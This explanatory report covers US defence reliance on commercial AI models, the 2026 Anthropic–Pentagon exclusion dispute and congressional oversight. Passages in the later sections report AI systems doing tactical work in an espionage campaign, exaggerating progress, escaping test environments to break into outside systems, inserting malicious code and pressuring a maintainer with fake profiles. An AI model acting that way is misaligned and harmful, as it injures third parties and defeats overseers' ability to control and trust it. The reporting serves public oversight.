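# National-security dependence on commercial AI models, leverage over their developers, and congressional oversight

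## How commercial AI models entered US defence and intelligence work

US defence and intelligence agencies do part of their work with AI models that private companies built mainly for civilian customers. The best known are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, and Grok from xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Each company decides what to train next and on what terms to sell. Unlike most customers, the government can also regulate a supplier or bar it from contracts. An agency's reliance on a company's model raises the questions of which side gains power over the other and whether Congress gains a reason to supervise the company as well as the agency.

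These questions became practical in early 2026, when the Defense Department set out to remove Anthropic from its systems after the company refused to drop two limits on the use of Claude. (The present administration calls it the Department of War, the name used in its press releases.) Much of the argument since then has been about dependence. A user depends on a model if replacing it would involve serious expense, delay or loss of capability. Most published figures on military AI measure use, which does not by itself establish dependence.

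### From the developer to a classified network

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Training one produces a very large set of numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without help from the company that trained it. Developers therefore fear theft of the weights, but the same property lets a government run a copy on machines that the developer cannot reach.

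Ordinary customers send prompts over the internet to servers that the developer or a cloud company operates. Classified networks are separate from the public internet, so the model has to be installed on them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the department, gives the fullest public account of this process. Anthropic provides the model to the department or to a prime contractor, which holds the main contract and hires other companies. Cloud providers and the department then test the model with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic responds to feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. The department approves the model for operational use only after this testing.

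Commercial AI models reached defence and intelligence agencies through large technology companies. When Anthropic announced its Defense Department agreement in July 2025, it said Claude was already part of "mission workflows on classified networks" through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor. Amazon Web Services supplied the infrastructure for the versions of Claude made for national-security users.

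A developer has little technical control over a copy of its model once it is deployed. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to a deployed model. The company cannot alter the model, shut it down or read the department's prompts. It also cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a new model, which is tested and then replaces the old one. The developer still has a contract, including a usage policy that forbids certain uses. As of January 2026, the policy for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The companies whose platforms carried Claude into the department had agreed to those terms, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

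Safeguards also differ between versions of a model. Those on commercial Claude monitor for harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Those on Claude Gov, the line made for national-security users, only record risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version, and Claude refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners resolved the problem. A developer can therefore affect an agency's work without any remote control over the model, because it determines much of the model's behaviour before delivery.

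### The adoption record, 2024 to 2026

The military needed outside suppliers before it signed any of these contracts. In the thesis *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) pointed out that commercial industry funds and leads most AI development, for civilian purposes, whereas national-security needs and federal money drove earlier military technologies. Bowne surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and found that they considered the department an attractive customer despite its contracting rules. Bowne recommended wider use of "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules and leave more room for negotiation and later changes. Anthropic's 2025 award was an agreement of this type.

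Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Defense Department has used Claude Gov since March 2025. The public learned of Claude Gov's use about three months after it began, through Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). According to the announcement, agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" had already deployed the models, which refuse less often when handling classified material and work better with intelligence documents, critical languages and cybersecurity data. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites an unnamed person familiar with the product who said the models were in use in top secret environments.

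The Defense Department's counterintelligence agency also gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. In June 2025 Claude was authorised for government cloud work up to Impact Level 5, the department's category for the most sensitive unclassified work. In August the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced a deal to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, including Congress.

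In June 2025, OpenAI won a Department of Defense agreement worth up to $200 million to build "agentic" systems, which carry out tasks as well as producing text. Anthropic, Google and xAI each won a similar agreement in July. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) notes that the total reaches $800 million only if the department takes up every option, and compares that total with OpenAI's annualised revenue of $10 billion and a defence budget of roughly $1 trillion. Even the full amount, shared among four developers, would equal 8 percent of OpenAI's annualised revenue, so on these figures the department was a prestigious but financially minor customer.

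Use spread far beyond specialists in December 2025, when the War Department opened GenAI.mil, a website that gives its workforce access to commercial models. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, told a conference that 3 million employees, service members and contractors would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week. The launch release (War Department, 2025) presented Google's Gemini for Government as the first of several models on the site, and Grok and ChatGPT followed. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, says the benefit to users is the chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". The site was cleared at launch for controlled unclassified information, and the department intended ChatGPT for work on planning, policy, logistics and administration.

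The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, released on 1 May 2026, reports more than 1.3 million users, tens of millions of prompts and hundreds of thousands of agents five months after the launch. That is over two-fifths of the workforce, based on Michael's estimate of its size. The count does not distinguish between someone who tried the site once and an office that needs it to meet its deadlines. With three rival models on the site, an employee who lost one could also switch to another the same day, at least for routine paperwork.

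Tiron (2026) reported in *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* that, until shortly before March 2026, Anthropic supplied the only AI system that could operate in the Defense Department's classified cloud, and that defence staff favoured Claude Gov for its ease of use. When President Trump told federal agencies on 27 February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude at once and the Treasury removed it within about a week, but the Defense Department gave its own components 180 days. Although the long deadline may reflect bureaucratic caution as well as need, together with the lack of a second system it is better evidence of dependence than any count of prompts.

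The department moved to end that situation on 1 May 2026, when it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services to place AI on classified networks. Oracle joined the list a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The agreements cover Impact Level 6, the tier for information classified up to Secret, and Impact Level 7 above it. They allow "lawful operational use", and the department presented them as part of an effort to prevent "vendor lock", where a buyer cannot leave a supplier.

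Not all eight companies can substitute for Claude. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle are mainly cloud providers in this market, and NVIDIA mainly makes chips. Reflection, a start-up, had not yet released a model when the department chose it, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Massachusetts Democrat, noted in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. That leaves OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as the suppliers on the list best known for their own frontier models. As a buyer, the department is still in a much better position with three such suppliers than with one.

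### What Congress can compel

Congress can question an AI company, or the department that hires it, in several ways. These differ mostly in what happens if the recipient doesn't respond.

Any member of Congress may write to a company or department, but no law requires a reply. In a letter dated 6 July 2026, Warren asked Hegseth ten questions, requested the full text of the eight agreements and set her own deadline of 20 July. She also complained that the department had given no details of the contracts despite earlier congressional requests, including her letter of 23 March. A letter can still draw attention and put a refusal on the record, but a company or department that expects no further action can ignore it.

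A congressional committee's request to testify has little legal force, and its weight comes from what the committee can do next. In November 2025 the House Homeland Security Committee asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to testify about a Chinese espionage campaign that had used Claude. Amodei was free to decline, and Logan Graham, who led Anthropic's team testing models for dangerous abilities, appeared at the hearing on 17 December. Most witnesses appear by invitation. Those who lie can be prosecuted for perjury or, even if they have not taken an oath, for knowingly making false statements to a committee's investigation.

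A subpoena is an order to testify or produce documents. House rules give the power to issue one to committees and subcommittees, which often delegate it to the chair. In the Senate, the standing committees hold the power, and each committee's rules determine whether the chair needs a vote or the agreement of the senior minority member. An individual member cannot issue a subpoena, so Warren could not have compelled answers to her ten questions by herself. If a witness refuses to comply, the full chamber can vote to refer the matter for prosecution as a misdemeanour, punishable by one to twelve months in jail, but in practice the Justice Department decides whether to bring the case. Congress can also ask a court to enforce the subpoena, but that may take too long to help the inquiry.

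The Supreme Court held in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) that Congress may compel private persons to give evidence to help it make laws, and in *Watkins v. United States* (1957) that it may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. A committee therefore needs a legislative purpose, and considering rules for military AI suppliers is one. The committee would have that purpose even if the department could replace every model overnight, because Congress may legislate on defence purchasing and interstate commerce. Dependence on a developer's models affects whether Congress should question the developer, and how urgently, but adds little to its legal power to do so.

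Reports required by statute are stronger than letters because the duty to report does not lapse when a member loses interest. One such duty applied in March 2026. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252, one of two laws that let the department exclude a supplier as a supply chain risk, the secretary must notify congressional committees and explain the risk and the basis for the decision. Tiron reported that Hegseth's notice went to House and Senate leaders and to panels including Appropriations, Armed Services and Intelligence. In it, Hegseth asserted that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later observed that the letters did not describe which less intrusive measures the department had considered. The notice requirement did not give the committees a veto, but it produced a document that a judge could examine.

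Congress could extend such duties to the developers. In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, proposed a bill requiring companies with Defense Department AI deals of $100 million or more to report to the department on their security. They would have to report incidents such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours of discovering them (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The reports would go to the defense secretary, and Congress would learn of their contents only if the law also provided for that or a committee asked. Another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a markup, where a committee amends a bill and votes on it. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the markup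 held in September and language on AI containment added.

Members often try to get defence legislation through that process by attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, the yearly law through which Congress sets defence policy. The NDAA authorises spending, though separate appropriations laws provide the money, and it can require the department to write contract rules, run a programme or send a report. Because Congress passes one every year, it includes many measures that would never get a vote alone. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for fiscal year 2027 on 8 December 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot programme on automated data-security tools for AI systems, in section 234, and the yearly intelligence authorisation, which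 is one of its nine divisions.

### Chronology

The dispute between Anthropic and the department went through two courts because it involved two exclusion laws. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and the district court in California ruled for Anthropic on that law. The broader law, section 4713 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic lost on that law in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The panel split 2–1, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case, based on three earlier reversals of rulings that favoured the executive. Seventeen former officials had also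 urged the court to reconsider, warning of a threat to all defence contractors (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026).

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Nov 2025 | House Homeland Security Committee asks Amodei to testify | Committee letter |
| 4 Dec 2025 | Amodei and Michael begin three months of emails over contract terms | U.S. District Court |
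| 9 Dec 2025 | Defense Department launches GenAI.mil with Gemini | War Department |
| 17 Dec 2025 | Graham testifies for Anthropic | Committee hearing |
| 9 Jan 2026 | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract | U.S. District Court |
| 24 Feb 2026 | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 27 February to accept all lawful uses | U.S. District Court |
| 27 Feb 2026 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic; Hegseth announces a supply chain risk designation, citing its usage limits | U.S. District Court |
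| 28 Feb 2026 | OpenAI publishes an account of its own agreement with the department | Warren |
| 3 Mar 2026 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under section 3252 and writes to congressional committees | U.S. District Court |
| 5 Mar 2026 | Department orders removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days | U.S. District Court |
| 23 Mar 2026 | Warren sends Hegseth her first letter on the designation | Warren |
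| 7 Apr 2026 | Anthropic announces its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity; government partners later gain access | U.S. District Court |
| 8 Apr 2026 | Federal court denies Anthropic's motion to lift the risk label | Warren |
| 1 May 2026 | Department announces classified-network agreements with eight companies | War Department |
| 12 Jun 2026 | Commerce Department uses export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, until 1 July | Commerce Department action |
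| 16 Jun 2026 | Senate committee reports its NDAA | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 6 Jul 2026 | Warren asks Hegseth for the text of the eight agreements | Warren |
| 22 Jul 2026 | House passes its NDAA | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 24 Aug 2026 | Subramanyam's call for a FRONTIER Act markup appears in the press | Kelley |
| 27 Aug 2026 | California court rules for Anthropic on section 3252 and on its free-speech and due-process claims | U.S. District Court |
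| 25 Sep 2026 | News of the D.C. Circuit's ruling for the department | Reuters |
| 8 Oct 2026 | News of the Banks–Gillibrand reporting bill | Vincent |
| 13 Oct 2026 | Anthropic petitions for a rehearing | Morse |
| 21 Oct 2026 | News of the former officials' brief | Vincent |
| 8 Dec 2026 | Senate committee leaders release the negotiated NDAA text | Senate Armed Services Committee |

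## The argument that dependence justifies scrutiny of the developer

On 2 April 2026 Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat prominent in the House on AI and cybersecurity, wrote to Amodei about security at Anthropic. Two days earlier the company had accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, the second such leak in little more than a year. "Claude is a critical part of our national security operations," Gottheimer wrote, according to Axios' *Gottheimer presses Anthropic on source code leaks*. He argued that the United States would lose an edge it had worked hard to maintain if anyone replicated Claude. On this view, a private company's internal security is a matter for Congress because national security operations depend on its product.

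Gottheimer opened by supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Defense Department, and said the decision to block Claude from government contracts could set the country back in its AI race with China. He wanted agencies to keep using Claude and Anthropic to guard it better.

Gottheimer also pressed Amodei on why Anthropic had weakened some of its internal safety rules. According to AI Productivity's *Congressman Presses Anthropic on Claude Code Source Leak and Safety Rollbacks*, the company had dropped a commitment in late February to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Gottheimer feared that hackers backed by the Chinese Communist Party, who had exploited Claude in 2025, would use Anthropic's forthcoming Mythos model for more attacks. He wanted Anthropic to do "everything it can" to stop Chinese companies such as DeepSeek from distilling Claude, which means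 training their own models on its outputs to copy some of its abilities. In the letter, he also asked Amodei what Claude could do, how people might misuse it and how exposed it was to further attacks.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a Claude Code release had included "some internal source code" but no sensitive customer data or credentials. The spokesperson called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said the company was introducing measures to prevent a repeat. Nobody has shown that an intruder got into Anthropic's systems, but the explanation is less reassuring about the company's control over what it publishes, since a rival can read the files however they became public. The leak exposed the code of a tool built around the model, not the model weights, so it did not by itself allow anyone to replicate Claude.

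### The steps of the reasoning

Written out in full, Gottheimer's argument runs as follows:

1. Claude serves important national-security work, and the agencies using it could not easily do without it.
2. If a rival country copied Claude, the United States would lose part of its advantage.
3. Anthropic controls most of the protection against copying, so it should account for that protection.
4. Congress oversees national security, so its members may ask for the account and for changes in Anthropic's practices.

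Gottheimer stated the claims about Claude's importance and the cost of copying outright. His questions to Amodei take the rest for granted.

The evidence for Claude's importance was good at the time. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* cites sources familiar with the military's use of AI who said that US forces were using Claude in the war on Iran. One source said its main task was to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than a human analyst could. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day. He was describing AI-assisted targeting as a whole, so the figure doesn't show how much of the work Claude did.

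Statements from the officials who had to replace Claude are more useful, because these officials had no reason to flatter Anthropic. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products in early March but let commanders apply for exemptions by showing that the work was mission-critical and that "no viable alternative exists". That condition suggests she was not sure that a substitute was available everywhere.

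Yet the department did eventually manage without Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that, as of September, the department expected to have all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of a BBC story, puts the end of use in early October. It explains that the department missed its original target of late August because several systems contained Claude, including Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that sorts and analyses intelligence. Replacing Claude took about seven months, during a war, which fits the definition of dependence. Gottheimer's premise was therefore true of the Defense Department in April but no longer true by the autumn.

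Solid evidence supports the claim that copying is a threat. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had identified industrial-scale campaigns by three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, to extract Claude's capabilities. The campaigns involved more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts, according to company figures reported in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*. They bear more directly on Gottheimer's fear of replication than the source-code leak does, because their purpose was to reproduce what the model can do.

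It is less clear that the harm depends on the government's use of Claude. Suppose China stole a perfect copy. If the US military also used Claude, both sides would have the same tool and the United States would have lost a lead. If the US military had given Claude up for something weaker, China would be ahead, so the theft would do more damage even though no agency depended on the model. The loss of a competitive edge is therefore a reason to protect any very capable American model, including one with no government customers.

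Government use does add a narrower danger. An enemy who has a copy of a model and knows that American analysts rely on it can study its mistakes and look for material that would mislead it. That danger ends when the analysts change models. It would be a better reason for a special duty on military suppliers than the one Gottheimer chose, because it arises only where an agency relies on the model.

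The argument is at its best when it moves from the danger of copying to a duty on Anthropic. The department can protect the copy of Claude installed on its classified network, but it cannot protect the weights on Anthropic's own machines, and it would not notice 24,000 suspicious accounts on Anthropic's commercial service. Only the company can explain how it guards the weights, how it detects distillation and why its release process failed twice. Anthropic's Top Secret facility clearance establishes that the company is fit to handle the government's secrets, but not that it protects its own commercial models well enough against a foreign laboratory.

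However, the duty extends only as far as the reason for it. Gottheimer's questions about the leak and distillation concern copying. His questions about the abandoned commitment to halt development and about hackers using Mythos concern how dangerous a model Anthropic might build or release. Congress would have the same grounds for asking this second group of questions if the government had never used Claude. A defender of the letter could reply that Anthropic determines much of the model's behaviour before delivery, so an agency relying on Claude needs to know how carefully the company tests it. That is a fair argument from dependence, but it concerns whether the model works properly rather than whether a rival copies it.

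As a member of Congress, Gottheimer needed no special justification for asking questions. Asking for changes requires more justification, because somebody has to decide how much security is enough. "Everything it can" doesn't settle that, because Anthropic could end distillation through its commercial service by closing the service, which Gottheimer presumably did not want.

Six weeks later, Gottheimer was more specific. In a letter of 13 May 2026, published by the Office of Rep. Latta (2026), he and 34 other members of both parties warned that China would "almost certainly try to obtain, copy, or steal" systems comparable to Mythos. They said any scheme for sharing such models with defenders should include secure weights, monitoring that respects privacy, checks on customers' identities and a quick way to revoke access. Whether a company has these measures is a question of fact. The members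 addressed the letter to Sean Cairncross, the White House national cyber director, and asked for a federal plan rather than asking Anthropic to adopt the measures on their authority alone.

### Requests based on danger to the public

Other members have questioned Anthropic on national-security grounds without basing their case on the government's dependence. One way to tell the two arguments apart is to ask whether the members would still have had a reason to write if no agency had ever bought Claude.

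On 26 November 2025, Andrew Garbarino, chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, and two subcommittee chairmen, Andy Ogles and Josh Brecheen, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify because a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage. Their letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2025) draws on Anthropic's own report of the campaign. The attackers tried to break into about 30 targets, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in several cases. They split the operation into small technical tasks that each looked routine, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Claude also exaggerated its progress and invented some credentials, which limited its value to the attackers.

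The three chairmen were worried about what a hostile state could do with a commercial American model "even when providers maintain strong safeguards". They credited Anthropic with a central role in detecting and disrupting the campaign, so they wanted Amodei partly as an expert. They cited as their authority House Rule X, which gives the committee jurisdiction over homeland security policy. In the letter, they listed government agencies among the victims of the attack but did not mention that agencies had by then been using Claude for more than a year.

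The chairmen gave dependence a larger place in the letter they sent the same day to Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, than in their letter to Anthropic, which concerned foreign spies' use of its product in a cyberattack. In the Kurian letter, released by the House Homeland Security Committee (2025), they warned that attackers could use similar methods against "the cloud systems that support essential government and commercial functions". Axios' *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025) also connects the questions for Kurian to the government's reliance on private cloud services. A third letter went to Quantum Xchange, which sells protection against future code-breaking by quantum computers. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) explains the concern that spies might collect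 encrypted government and defence-industry data now and decrypt it later.

By the hearing on 17 December, Ogles had extended the argument from dependence to AI. In his opening statement, printed in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he said that AI, cloud computing and quantum technologies were "woven into" the work of governments and the collection and analysis of intelligence. He concluded that "oversight helps ensure that security keeps pace with adoption". This is a more general version of Gottheimer's reasoning. Ogles made no claim about any particular model, so the loss of a single supplier would not undermine his argument, but he also gave no reason to question one company before another.

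Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wrote to Amodei on 10 August 2026 with 21 colleagues. They cited Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic later attributed the incidents to a misconfigured test environment at an outside evaluator and said it had deliberately run the models without their usual cyber safeguards. Casar and his colleagues also cited a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure the person overseeing the project.

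The members cited "the serious risk that frontier AI models can pose" (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They thought breaches that went undetected for months could have serious implications for national security. But they were concerned about a model attacking outsiders, and none of their 17 questions concerns the military's use of Claude. They asked when each break-in began, when Anthropic found out and what data the models took. They also asked how often in the past year a model had left its authorised environment, and whether a compromised model could influence the training or testing of a later one.

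In one question, Casar and his colleagues challenged Anthropic's explanation that the models had believed the internet access was simulated. The company had based this explanation on the reasoning that the models wrote out during the tests. The lawmakers cited Anthropic's own research, which had found that such reasoning often leaves out what drives a model's behaviour, and asked what other evidence the company had. They requested the test logs and answers by 24 August, and called for hearings, a full investigation and federal rules. Casar (2026) repeated many of the questions in another letter on 2 September and called the company's reply "insufficient".

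Casar sent a similar letter to OpenAI on the same day, after one of OpenAI's models had escaped a test and hacked another organisation. *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) uses much the same language about the risk from frontier models. This is the clearest sign that the case for writing did not depend on either company's standing with the Defense Department, which by then was removing one company's models and bringing in the other's.

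Gottheimer has also argued from danger to the public. His later letter about Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave about forty companies access to Mythos, concerned confidentiality terms that stopped participants from sharing what they learned about software flaws. Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns* (2026) records that he appealed to the danger for utilities and hospitals. Of these requests to Anthropic, only the April letter uses the government's reliance on Claude as a justification, and only for some of its questions. Dependence is therefore a minor theme in what members have written to the company. Danger to the public has given them a reason for scrutiny that covers every frontier developer and still applies after a contract ends.

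### The government was already removing Claude

The date of Gottheimer's letter, 2 April, is awkward. Trump had told agencies to stop using Anthropic's products five weeks earlier, and Davies had already given the Defense Department 180 days to remove them. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin blocked Trump's directive and the section 3252 designation while the case went on, but she delayed her order for seven days, until the day Gottheimer wrote. The *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) also left the department free to move to other AI suppliers by lawful means.

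Davies's second memo, which renewed the department's order to remove Claude, is dated the same day that Gottheimer called Claude critical to national security. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), it repeated her first memo almost word for word but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". It also restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September. A critic could say that if the government did not want Claude, it needed no assurances from Anthropic.

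The reply is that an agency depends on a supplier until the replacement works, even if its leaders have already decided to switch. In April the switch had barely begun. A security failure in those months could have been especially harmful, because commanders would have had to keep using a model they no longer trusted or work without it. Gottheimer also opposed the removal, and a member who wants agencies to keep using a model has good reason to ask whether its maker protects it.

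This reply works for April 2026 but gets weaker with every system the department moved. By October, an appeals court had upheld the exclusion, Reuters reported, and the department's reliance gave Congress little reason to single out Anthropic. The same reasoning now applies to OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, whose models the department has been bringing onto its classified networks. Having several suppliers reduces the harm if one fails, because work can move to another. It does not reduce the harm from copying in the same way, and may increase it, because each additional developer gives rivals another place to steal a model the military uses.

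### The agency as supervisor

Another objection is that the agency that buys the model should supervise Anthropic's security, rather than Congress. The Defense Department tests models before use, knows how it uses them and can write security requirements into a contract. A member of Congress with a small staff has none of these advantages. The department can also discuss classified details with a cleared supplier, whereas a public letter invites a public answer that Chinese intelligence can read.

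Members have often taken their questions directly to the executive branch. In April 2026 Representatives George Whitesides and Chrissy Houlahan, both Democrats, asked Hegseth to explain the consequences of excluding Anthropic. *Reps. Whitesides, Houlahan Demand Pentagon Explain Cybersecurity Capability Gap*, published by Whitesides's office, quotes his complaint that "we're blocking our own military" from using powerful American cybersecurity tools. In June a bipartisan group asked the Commerce Department what evidence and standards it had applied in its export controls on AI models, citing the models' importance to the economy and national security, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. These members started from much the same premise as Gottheimer, that the country needs the models, and concluded that officials should explain their decisions.

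The executive branch has also begun to demand reports from AI companies. On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that every AI company must immediately disclose incidents involving its models and repair the harm. The demand followed Anthropic's admission that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The State Department processed none of them and said its systems had not been hacked. The task force called the new duty "not optional", but Curi and colleagues point out that it did not say how it would enforce the duty or what penalty a company would face for failing to report.

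Even with a penalty attached, supervision by the executive would have gaps, because the department is also a customer. When it badly needs a model, as it did in the spring of 2026, it has a motive to overlook weaknesses that would force it to stop using the model. It may also be in a dispute with the supplier. Emil Michael, a co-chair of the task force, argued with Amodei over contract terms for three months before Hegseth moved to exclude the company. An official in that position may still be fair about a security incident, but Congress has good reason to want a second source of information.

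Each side also has facts the other lacks. Anthropic cannot read the department's prompts, so only the department, not Amodei, could have told Gottheimer how critical Claude was, and to which operations. The department cannot see Anthropic's commercial accounts, where the distillation took place. To test Gottheimer's argument, a committee would need to ask the department what would happen if it lost the model, and ask the developer what would stop a rival from copying it. Gottheimer wrote only to the developer and asserted the department's dependence on the model. The objection is right that he left out an essential witness, but the department could not have answered his questions about distillation.

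### Other critical suppliers

If dependence entitles Congress to examine Anthropic's security, it seems to entitle Congress to examine every company the government would struggle to replace, including cloud providers, chipmakers, Palantir and many small firms that make a single part. Some who favour scrutiny would accept this. The Homeland Security chairmen questioned Google about its cloud on similar grounds, and few people would find it strange for Congress to ask how a company that hosts government data keeps out intruders.

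Gottheimer's argument also has a principled limit, because it applies only when a supplier is hard to replace and copying its product would give a rival a real advantage. AI models differ from most military goods on the second condition. A spy who steals the drawings of a jet engine still needs special alloys, skilled workers and years of practice to build one, while anyone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. A cloud provider may be harder to replace than an AI developer, but a thief who breaks into its systems gets the customers' data, not the data centres. Congress has reason to question both kinds of company, though about different things.

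Deciding which developers qualify would be harder in practice, because the government does not always know whose models it uses. In July 2026 the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. Breaking Defense notes that software companies often build on one another's products, so a user may not realise an application relies on Claude. If contractors needed weeks and a formal order to trace one developer, a committee would find it hard to list every developer the military depends on.

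The Banks–Gillibrand bill avoids the difficulty by setting a $100 million contract threshold. A contract's value is much easier to check than dependence, but it is a rough substitute. A developer that sells mainly through a contractor such as Palantir may have no large contract of its own even when the military relies heavily on its model. The threshold would also miss a developer that sells nothing to the government but whose model would be just as valuable to a thief. Members would have to justify questioning that company by pointing to what its model could do to the public, as Casar did.

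## The Pentagon's argument that a supplier's restrictions are a security risk

The Defense Department's argument also started from its dependence on Claude. But while Gottheimer feared that a foreign rival would copy the model, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth feared that Anthropic would limit what the military could do with it. He wanted Anthropic to give up its limits or leave the department's supply chain, neither of which required Congress to question the company.

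The department argues that the government, not Anthropic, should decide how the armed forces may use AI, even if the company is honest and its limits are sensible. Congress, the president and the courts determine what the armed forces may lawfully do. Congress can forbid a use of AI by passing a law that binds every agency and supplier, whereas a developer's usage policy covers only its own model and is written by people who answer to the company's owners and directors. A commander who has built a plan around a model also needs to know beforehand that it will work. If the supplier objects during an operation, soldiers may die before the legal dispute is settled.

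Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, made the Pentagon's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that a security risk arises when a supplier the military relies on "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the department in the D.C. Circuit, compared with fifteen supporting Anthropic.

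A contract allowing all lawful uses leaves the decision with elected lawmakers only where Congress has set clear limits. Where it has set none, the executive branch decides. The president is still more answerable to voters than a company's board, but the claim that the public has already set the limits is weaker in those cases.

### The two restrictions and the failed talks

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth signed a memorandum directing the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. The rule applied to every developer, but it conflicted with Anthropic's existing terms. The company had loosened its usage policy for national-security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Undersecretary Emil Michael had been arguing with Amodei over contract terms since early December.

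The talks continued for another six weeks. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic accept an "all lawful uses" term by the 27th. Amodei refused publicly on the 26th. The next day Hegseth announced that he would exclude the company and accused it of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", a phrase the appeals court later quoted.

The two sides disagreed less about the uses themselves than this language suggests. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the department said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the prohibited purposes. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because, according to Reuters, it believed AI was not yet reliable enough to be used in them safely. It opposed domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, an objection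 that better technology would not remove.

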